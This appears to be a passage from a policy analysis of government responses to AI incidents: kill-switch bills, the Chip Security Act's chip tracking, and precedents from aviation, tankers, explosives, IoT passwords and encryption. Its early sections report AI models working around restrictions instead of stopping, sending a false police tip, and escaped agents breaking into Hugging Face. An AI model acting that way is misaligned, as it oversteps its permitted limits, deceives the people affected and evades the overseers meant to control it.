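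A similar proposal has also stalled in the Senate. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. He then asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure is quick but lets a single senator stop a bill, and Rand Paul did, as Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*. The block is therefore little evidence of how many senators would vote for the measure.

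Three more powerful senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a stricter bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

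Their draft would also override state AI laws, as would the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As introduced, that bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection. Depending on how Congress settles this, a federal response to the incidents could leave California with weaker rules than it would otherwise have.

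By then, several industry leaders were asking for government action. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Congress still had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), even though escaped agents had broken into a technology company. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

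### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

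In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the site's system marked it as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The complaint was that Anthropic found and disclosed the problem too slowly, and the obvious remedy would be rules on incident reporting. California and Britain both announced plans for AI developers in November, but these also followed the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is hard to say how much the October report contributed. The ninety days after that report end in early January, so more responses could still come.

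### How much five cases can tell

All five incidents involved closed models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In each case officials knew which company to contact, and the company could ban an account, suspend a model or end a test. A model-level response is easiest under these conditions, so the incidents provide very little evidence of what governments would do if nobody could switch the model off.

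The five cases also should not be counted as five separate victories for model-level rules, because they were not independent. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act used both the June and July incidents to promote it, and the later responses came from politicians who already knew about the earlier events.

The harm was also small, except in Tumbler Ridge, where AI's contribution is uncertain. Congress may treat a citywide blackout as an emergency even if it sees a breach at Hugging Face as a technical problem. An attack that killed hundreds of people could make much more expensive measures acceptable, including ones that take years to reach most of the chips in use.

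By early December none of the American bills had become law. The only binding federal measure that clearly followed one of these incidents was export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted less than a month. So far the record supports the prediction that officials will try model-level rules first, but it is also consistent with the prediction that they will ultimately do very little.

The kill-switch bills contain no chip duties, but their supporters do not necessarily oppose such duties. Some officials may have called for chip measures after the 2026 incidents, as Magaziner and Thanedar did after the espionage campaign. Chip tracking also already had its own bill, so its supporters had little reason to add it to another.

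## The chip-tracking bill before Congress and how soon it could take effect

The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law than any of the kill-switch bills, and no AI incident prompted it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, the physicist who has suggested placing trusted modules close to chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. The bill would have the Commerce Department require protection against smuggling for exported advanced AI chips.

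*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the act into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final version is very likely to become law. But the leaders had not yet released that version and could still change or drop the act. In 2025, Congress left a different chip bill out of the NDAA after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against including it.

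### What the act would require

In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a revised version of the act to the House's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The revised version covers advanced chips already subject to export controls, and computers containing them, but only if companies design or market them for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

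The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which later resold half of them to a company in Thailand, the act would apply to both sales. It would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, and a company that manufactures chips but doesn't design them, such as TSMC, would have no duties under it.

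Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets someone check reliably whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the buyer was supposed to install the chips;
- regular statements from an American company, or another organisation that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all of its chips;
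- location checks, in which a trusted server times the chip's replies;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. In Malaysia, for example, it might accept signed statements from a large American cloud provider, as long as the provider kept continuous control of its chips, but require a little-known local company to run location software.

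This is tracking, the mildest form of chip mandate. The first two options, audits and signed statements, do not involve a feature in the chip. If Commerce relied entirely on them, the Chip Security Act would create an inspection regime for exports without creating a chip mandate.

The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that might hinder how a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses reassure chip companies, but they do not clearly prohibit Commerce from imposing such requirements. The amendment preserves Commerce's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a future administration might argue that it could use that law to impose stronger export controls.

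The act would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but would not require it to. Commerce could make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information. The record might be the most useful part of the act after an attack run on chips abroad, because investigators could look up who was supposed to have the chips.

The department could waive any of the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with the growing supply of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. This is a demanding test, but the department itself would decide whether the three findings were justified.

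### How the bill became more flexible

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) presented tracking as a way to sell more chips as well as stop smuggling. If the government could detect diversion, it could relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to more partner countries. The June amendment keeps this idea and calls for Commerce to recommend such changes.

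The bill's text changed over the following year to give companies more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website listed audits and certifications among the permitted mechanisms. An August amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) was stricter in one respect, requiring a mechanism "that permits location verification" before anyone could export a chip. By June 2026 the bill required only that the mechanism show whether someone had diverted the chip, which an audit can do without any signal from the chip.

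The March 2026 version of the bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, also extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The original bill would have obliged Commerce to require any better mechanisms it later judged appropriate, but the March version only allowed it to. Rehman, a blogger who has no legal background and wants much stricter AI rules, assumes that pressure from chip companies caused the delays, which is plausible but unproven.

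The June amendment differs from the March wording that Rehman quotes in two more ways. Commerce originally had to require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires this only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. The March version also made companies tell Commerce whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering, and the amendment made that reporting rule optional. Under the June wording, an administration that disliked chip tracking could comply with the law while requiring very little of Nvidia.

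Rehman's best criticism is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might be able to predict. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, also make some visits at short notice so that nobody has time to move the evidence. A recent prosecution suggests this is a real problem. Defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An auditor who counted boxes and read serial numbers could miss that. A location check based on a secret key in each chip would be harder to fool, so audits, the cheapest way to comply with the act, may also be the easiest for smugglers to defeat.

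### What moved the bill

The bill began as a response to fears about China. According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), it addressed concerns in a report by a House committee on China, which said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used advanced Nvidia chips. The bill then spent ten months in committee.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server company, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the bill new urgency. On 25 March the Justice Department announced another case, over an alleged plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote the next day, a week after the Super Micro charges. The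 committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* justified the bill as a way to stop diversion and keep American chips from the Chinese military.

News reports on 14 July said that the Senate would fold the bill and two others into its version of the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the machines that make them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. OpenAI revealed only a week later that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot explain the Senate's plan.

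A scandal at Nvidia gave the bill its final push. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies having shared any sensitive information, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. The scandal drew attention to whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China, which matters much more for chip policy.

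House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company had not known. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. The department, which would write the tracking rules, is therefore also under suspicion.

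Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let it look at some of the boxes, but Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. His testimony supported the case for the bill, because it showed that the world's leading chip designer could inspect a customer's data centres, become suspicious and still not be sure where its chips had gone.

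The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the three bills that day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Faisal reports that his was the last approval the package needed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), many other Republicans had come to support tighter export controls during November. In a Reagan Institute poll, 57% supported strict limits on chip sales to China and 36% opposed them, but the question did not cover tracking.

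Some conservatives still objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued in November that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry. President Trump could also object, but to block the measures he would have to veto the whole bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending and would have to sign. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace published that estimate on the morning of the hearing, so it probably doesn't reflect Scott's endorsement, which would make the chance higher.

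The bill's progress closely fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The sponsors had a draft ready 18 months before the scandal, and the scandal gave more politicians a reason to support it. The scandal also matched the bill very well, since chips had allegedly gone missing and the bill was meant to find missing chips. That close match makes the episode weak evidence that legislators would turn to a chip mandate after an AI attack.

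### Whether supporters cited AI dangers

They rarely did so in the debates that mattered most. Scott's opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*) is about winning a race to develop AI, stopping smugglers and making companies obey the law. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress should "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but she treated this as a separate fight for the next Congress. She argued for the chip bills by saying that people who disagree about AI regulation can still agree that the Chinese military should not have American AI technology.

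The June amendment has the same emphasis. It would require an annual Pentagon report on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI, but it does not mention biological attacks or AI systems that escape human control.

David Feith made a closer connection in June, when his testimony to the same committee linked Anthropic's Mythos model to chip smuggling. If a model can find security flaws well enough to worry its own developer, it matters more who has the chips to build another one. The danger in this argument is still mostly what China might do with a powerful model, so the argument would justify stopping exports to China but not tracking the chips that American companies use at home.

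Some of the bill's supporters worry about AI itself. They include CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of an AI safety organisation, and Ted Lieu, who was one of the original cosponsors in 2025, more than a year before he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Rehman wants chip records partly because they could help verify a future treaty limiting AI development. These supporters have joined people with very different aims, and the coalition can hold together as long as the bill only tracks exported chips. It might not survive an attempt to move from tracking chips to controlling how they are used, which would appeal to the safety groups but alarm members who want American companies to build AI as fast as possible.

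If the NDAA passes with the act in it, some form of chip tracking will be law before any major AI incident. A later incident could then lead to stronger tracking without a new act of Congress, since Commerce would already have the power to require better mechanisms for exports. It would also be harder to tell whether an incident had produced a chip mandate. The clearest sign that it had would be a requirement that goes beyond the act, such as tracking inside the United States, workload reporting or use control.

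### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives had privately told Foster that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview Foster gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

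Foster co-leads the bill, so he has an interest in saying so. He also admitted that Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions. But Nvidia's later actions make his account easier to believe. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country they are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters then whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" it to help prevent smuggling.

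The association and Foster may also have meant different things. A chip can easily send a signal to a server, but it is much harder to make that signal trustworthy when a smuggler owns the chip and has months to tamper with it, and nobody has shown that this works on millions of chips. Smaller chip designers may also find it harder than Nvidia would. "Untested" was therefore a fair description of large-scale tracking, but "infeasible" is a weak objection to this bill. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and a company that could not make location checks work might be able to use audits instead.

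Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, Faisal reports. The US government could use the data in audits. O'Gara and colleagues hoped for this when they argued for building the technology early, though Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure and not mainly for commercial reasons. If Commerce writes a rule in 2027, it can point to a system that Nvidia's customers already run.

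Fleet Intelligence still depends on the owner's cooperation. An honest neocloud will keep it running, but a smuggler could disconnect the chips, and the system would then show only that they had stopped reporting. That is useful if Nvidia knows who bought the chips and can refuse to sell that customer more, but it does not reveal where the chips are. Other prototypes, such as the H100 location checks and the fingerprinting method tested by Tee and Happel, have so far worked in demonstrations and small trials.

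Tracking would also miss some of the conduct that senators complained about. Scott said that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips may be where the seller said they would be, in which case they would pass every location check. The AI Overwatch Act deals with remote access separately. Location checks would also miss a terrorist group that rented chips from a legitimate data centre, because investigators would need to know who had used the chips and for what.

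Workload reporting could answer part of that question, but it would take longer to put in place. Reporting a simple total might need only new firmware, but reliably reporting what kind of work the chips were doing would also need agreed ways to combine readings from thousands of chips and an answer to the privacy objection. The June amendment calls for none of this, but it directs Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which could lead officials to consider stronger mechanisms later.

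Use control is probably the furthest from widespread use, although Foster plans to propose it first. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. If he does, Congress will already have a use-control draft when the next AI incident happens, which would weaken one of the strongest reasons to expect model-level rules instead. The engineering would still lag behind, because licensing has to work on chips whose owners want to break it, and a fault could also shut down computers at hospitals and banks.

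### The earliest dates

If Trump signs the NDAA in late December 2026 with the June wording intact, Commerce would have to begin its assessment at once and send Congress a report within 210 days, by late July 2027. The department would then have until late September to publish proposed rules and until late December 2027 to issue final ones and require the first mechanisms.

Commerce would have about three months between the proposed and final rules to hear from chip companies, foreign governments and security experts, which is fast for a federal agency. It would also have to decide how the rules apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. If it misses the deadline, the first mechanisms could arrive in 2028 or later. Audits and signed statements could start sooner than location checks, so Commerce might begin with them if time is short.

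Stronger tracking would come later. The Commerce Department would have until late 2028 to assess whether the mechanisms needed improving, and would repeat the assessment each year for three more years. It could require improvements within two years of finishing an assessment, so even those identified in the first assessment might not be compulsory until late 2030.

A major incident could shorten these times, because the amendment sets only deadlines and Commerce could act before them. But the department could do little to speed up a chip redesign. If an incident in 2027 led Congress to require a new hardware feature that took three years to reach production, the first chips with it would appear in 2030.

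### The chips already sold

How much the installed base would weaken a rule on new chips depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, that every new chip has the required feature from the day the rule takes effect, and that owners keep their old chips running. The share of capacity without the feature after *n* years is then:

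unmarked share = 1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ

If total AI computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, the share from chips that predate the rule falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. Supporters of chip mandates can fairly argue that such rapid growth makes a rule on new chips effective much sooner than a similar rule for cars or aircraft, which last for decades.

The number of unmarked chips, however, has not fallen, and for a biological or cyber attack that number matters more than their share of all chips. If there were ten million when the rule began, there are still ten million two years later, enough for a hundred training runs on the scale of a leading developer's in 2025. As newer chips improve, the old ones will gradually become less useful for training the world's best model, but they will still be as useful for running a model that is already dangerous, and better software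 may let them do more than they could when they were new.

Old chips would also make up a larger share of all chips than of total capacity, because each new generation is faster. If the chips sold after the rule were on average twice as fast as the old ones, unmarked chips would be 16% of capacity after two years but about 28% of all chips. The 28% figure is the relevant one for an inspector who has to find individual chips.

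The Chip Security Act covers only exports, which changes the result much more than these refinements do. The table starts with 100 units of capacity. It assumes that a quarter of new capacity is abroad, roughly the foreign share in 2025, and that the act covers all the chips in that quarter. This overstates the act's coverage, since China also makes its own AI chips.

| Years after the rule takes effect | Total capacity | Unmarked if the rule covers every new chip | Unmarked if it covers exports only |
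|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 1 | 250 | 100 (40%) | 213 (85%) |
| 2 | 625 | 100 (16%) | 494 (79%) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 (6%) | 1,197 (77%) |

Under an export-only rule, the unmarked share of the world's capacity never falls below 75%, because three-quarters of new chips stay in the United States without the feature. Total unmarked capacity grows to nearly five times its starting level after two years. Outside the United States, the rule works as well as a universal one would, and the unmarked share falls to 40% after one year and 16% after two. Because the smugglers operate there, the act could work quite well against them and still cover less than a quarter of the world's capacity.

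Until a rule takes effect, unmarked capacity grows as fast as total capacity. If capacity starts at 100 units when the law is signed and grows 2.5-fold a year, a rule that takes effect a year later would begin with 250 units of unmarked capacity. A rule requiring a hardware feature that took three years to reach production would begin with about 1,563. If that rule covered every new chip, only 16% of capacity would lack the feature two years later, but that 16% would be nearly 16 times all the capacity that existed when the law was signed.

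Officials could reduce these numbers by applying a rule to old chips through audits or firmware updates. The June amendment would do this to a limited extent. It covers a chip already abroad when someone resells or moves it, and it lets Commerce verify the location of chips that companies "exported" without clearly limiting this to future sales. Most honest owners would install an update, especially if Nvidia required it for technical support, but the owners the government most wanted to find would refuse.

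After an attack that used American data centres, Congress could extend the act to domestic chips by changing a few clauses. Many of those chips could probably report their locations through software. Congress would then be asking Microsoft, Google and Amazon to accept government tracking of their own computers. Nvidia's scandal has weakened opposition to tracking chips that might end up in China, but it gives those companies no reason to accept tracking in the United States.

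## What past disasters did to hardware rules in other industries

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 did too little harm to show how governments would respond to a catastrophe. After catastrophes in other industries, legislators sometimes required a safety feature in the product itself, sometimes ordered a study, and sometimes did nothing.

The table compares seven proposals that followed six disasters. The first four became mandates, and the last three failed or stalled.

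| Disaster | Proposed rule | Disaster to law | Law to full compliance | Did the technology exist? | Main opponents | Would it have prevented the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerritos mid-air collision, 1986 | Collision-avoidance equipment in airliners | 16 months | 6 years | Yes, as prototypes | Few opposed the idea; many wanted more time | Perhaps, if the other plane had reported its altitude |
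| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Double hulls on oil tankers | 17 months | 24 years | Yes, on 4% of tankers | Oil and shipping companies | No, but much less oil might have escaped |
| Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | Detectable markers in plastic explosives | 26 months to a treaty, 7 years to a US law | Up to 22 years from the treaty, for some military stocks | Yes | Little open opposition | Only with newly made explosive and suitable detectors |
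| Mirai botnet, 2016 | No shared default passwords on connected devices | 23 months (California) | 15 months, for new devices | Yes | Electronics trade groups | Largely, if it had covered devices already in use |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Tracers in other explosives | No mandate | – | Yes | Gun groups and explosives makers | No |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Controls on ammonium nitrate | Nearly 13 years | No final rule | Yes | Farm suppliers, over cost | Perhaps |
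| San Bernardino shooting, 2015 | Access to encrypted devices | No law | – | Partly | Apple and other technology companies | No |

### Two mid-air collisions

In September 1978 an airliner hit a small private plane over San Diego, and 144 people died. In August 1986 another airliner hit a small plane over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, and 82 people died. The first collision was deadlier, but it led only to a programme to develop cockpit warning equipment, with no set deadline, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account. After the second, Congress made the equipment compulsory on every airliner with more than 30 seats.

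The equipment, called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), sends out a signal that other planes answer automatically through their transponders. An onboard computer uses the replies to work out where those planes are. The system tells the pilot to climb or descend, typically when a collision is less than 25 seconds away.

Technology probably explains much of the difference between 1978 and 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment's *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989) traces the idea to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Engineers demonstrated a forerunner of TCAS in 1974, but it caused too much radio interference in crowded airspace unless airports installed expensive ground equipment. The FAA chose TCAS in 1981, and Piedmont Airlines began carrying an early version on two jets that November. By the time of the Cerritos collision, the FAA had spent more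 than $50 million on research and development.

Nineteen days after Cerritos, FAA head Donald Engen told reporters, "We're going to force the issue." Until then, the agency had left private companies to develop and install the collision-alert system voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (1986). The airlines' trade association said it was disappointed by earlier delays but wanted engineers to fix any faults first, because a false warning could cause an accident. The equipment would cost up to $100,000 per plane, or $300 million for the whole fleet.

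The law, signed in December 1987, required airlines to install the equipment within four years. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) records 70 public comments on its proposed rule, half of which raised concerns about the timetable. Many foreign commenters objected that the United States was acting before international standards existed. The FAA replied that it could not extend a deadline set by Congress.

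The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, warned that airlines might equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault that required major changes. In December 1989 Congress allowed up to two more years for installation. The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) moved the final deadline to the end of 1993. Large American carriers had to equip a fifth of their planes by the end of 1990 and half by the end of 1991, which gave officials time to see how the system behaved in ordinary traffic.

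TCAS alone might not have saved the Cerritos airliner. The small plane's transponder did not report altitude, and TCAS can advise a pilot to climb or descend only if the other plane reports its altitude. TCAS would have alerted the airliner's crew to a nearby plane, but they would have had to find it themselves. Congress therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace, including on small private planes. The risk of mid-air collision has since fallen by 90%, partly because of TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by The Air Current.

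### Double hulls and the oil industry

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act, signed in August 1990, required new tankers to have double hulls. A double hull has a second steel skin inside the first, with an empty space between them, so a rock that pierces the outer hull may not reach the oil. The airlines mostly argued about timing, but the oil industry fought the mandate itself and lost.

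The US Coast Guard supported double hulls as early as 1973 but had backed off by 1978 because of strong industry opposition in international negotiations, according to a state commission's report reproduced in the Alaska Legislature's *House Joint Resolution No. 72* (1990). The same file contains a letter calling for a mandate from the Shipbuilders Council of America, whose members stood to gain from building the ships. A trade newspaper, *The Journal of Commerce*, argued that Congress should let tanker owners choose the cheapest way to reduce spills.

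Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) credits outrage over the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. In *Coastal Oil Pollution*, Kurtz (2004) thinks this popular account is too simple, because the crisis combined with other short-term and long-term pressures. Moorman and Stone attribute the act's unanimous passage partly to three other spills within a single 24-hour period. But the bill was still stuck in June 1990, with oil companies opposing its double-hull clause, when a Norwegian tanker spilled millions of gallons into the Gulf of Mexico (The Texas Observer, 1990). Congress passed the bill less than two months later.

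Experts gave different assessments of how much a double hull would have helped the *Exxon Valdez*. The Coast Guard estimated that it would have reduced the spill by up to 60%. Henry Marcus, who chaired a national study of tanker design, said that the impact was strong enough to have punctured both hulls (Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991)). Both could be right, because the ship could have lost less oil and still caused a very large spill. The Alaskan commission thought that better traffic control would have prevented the wreck.

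The double-hull rule took a generation to reach every ship. Only 4% of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1990, and the first compulsory retirements of older ships came in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). The law barred most single-hulled tankers from American waters after 2010 but let some continue until 2015. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) explains that existing ships were difficult to convert and that retiring them faster would have badly disrupted shipping. A double hull is part of the ship's structure, so it was harder to retrofit than TCAS, which could be added to existing planes within a few years.

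Oil spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, before the double-hull rule could have had much effect. The National Research Council credits other changes, including better inspections and the much greater liability that the act requiring double hulls also imposed on companies that spilled oil. These rules on companies worked within a few years, but the hardware rule couldn't take full effect until old ships wore out and were replaced.

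Some of the new ships also met the rule but gave less protection than people had expected. Many double-hulled tankers had no wall running lengthwise through their cargo tanks, and the council estimated that these would lose about twice as much oil in an average accident as tankers that had one. Congress had required the second hull before regulators had worked out good design standards for it. A hurried chip mandate could similarly produce chips that comply with the rule but are easy to tamper with.

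The United States required double hulls on oil tankers without international agreement, after its earlier proposal for double bottoms had failed abroad. It could act alone because it accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil and could keep ships out of its waters. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, then adopted similar requirements for almost all the world's tankers.

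### Explosives and a single law with two outcomes

In December 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Another such bomb destroyed a French airliner nine months later. According to the US firearms and explosives agency (ATF 1999), the detection equipment of the time could hardly find plastic explosives, so governments drafted a treaty requiring manufacturers to add a chemical that would make them detectable. Manufacturers could choose from four chemicals, as ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* explains.

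Britain and Czechoslovakia started the initiative for a treaty on marking plastic explosives so they could be detected, a minister told the UK Parliament. Forty-one countries signed the treaty when it opened in March 1991. Czechoslovakia made Semtex, the explosive used at Lockerbie, so in this case the government of a leading producer supported the rule. Countries would have three years after the treaty took effect to destroy unmarked commercial stocks, and up to 15 years for some military stocks. The treaty took effect in June 1998, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010), so armed forces had until 2013 to deal with those stocks.

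Congress did not put the treaty into American law until April 1996. ATF's *Plastic Explosives Reminder* says that the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 prompted the law. The treaty was designed in response to an earlier bombing, and neither of these later bombs had plastic explosive as its main charge. The Oklahoma City bombers used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, mixed with fuel.

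Congress treated other explosives very differently in the same law. Supporters of tracers wanted manufacturers to add these microscopic coded particles, which survive an explosion and let investigators identify who made the explosive and when. Engineers had developed tracers in the 1970s, and Switzerland already required them. American gun groups and explosives makers objected that tracers might make explosives unstable and would lead to records on lawful buyers. Congress ordered a study that excluded black and smokeless gunpowder. In 1998 the experts who conducted it advised against requiring tracers at that time.

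The comparison is useful because the same legislators made both decisions in the same month. Marking plastic explosives affected a few manufacturers whose customers were mostly governments, while tracers would have affected mining companies and, if Congress had included gunpowder, millions of gun owners. Tracers would also have helped only after an explosion, and investigators at Oklahoma City managed without them by tracing the bombers' rental truck from a number stamped on its axle.

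Congress also did little at first about ammonium nitrate. Additives meant to make the fertiliser less explosive were not reliable enough, and farmers would have paid for them. In December 2007 Congress instead passed a law to regulate sales, under which the government would register buyers and sellers and check them for links to terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security proposed the detailed rules in 2011 and had not completed them more than a decade later. A chip-tracking law could also have little effect if the responsible agency never finishes the regulations.

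### Default passwords

In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and other connected devices, to overload a company that directs internet traffic. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unavailable for hours. Mirai had taken over the devices by trying a short list of factory passwords, which manufacturers had set on every unit and owners had never changed.

In September 2018, California passed a law requiring "reasonable" security in connected devices from January 2020. A device that people can log into from outside its local network must have a unique password or make its owner set a new one before first use. Electronics trade groups opposed the bill, but the change cost manufacturers very little. Congress passed a law in 2020 that covered only devices bought by the federal government. Britain banned shared default passwords from April 2024.

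This case has the fastest compliance and the least harmful incident in the table, which suggests that a cheap fix closely matched to the fault may become mandatory without a catastrophe. The link between the attack and the law is weaker than at Cerritos, though, because Californian legislators were also worried about privacy and insecure toys. The law also did nothing about the millions of vulnerable devices people already owned.

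### The Litt email

The dispute over encrypted phones is the case most like a strong chip mandate. Apple had begun designing iPhones so that only the user could read the stored data. Police and intelligence agencies argued that this would stop them from reading suspects' messages even with a court order, and officials wanted technology companies to be able to unlock their customers' devices.

In August 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, told colleagues in an email later obtained by *The Washington Post* that Congress was "very hostile" to a law on encryption. He thought the mood "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack or criminal event" if strong encryption could be shown to have hindered law enforcement (The Intercept, 2015). He saw value in "keeping our options open for such a situation" (*Post* article quoted by the national security blog emptywheel,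 2016).

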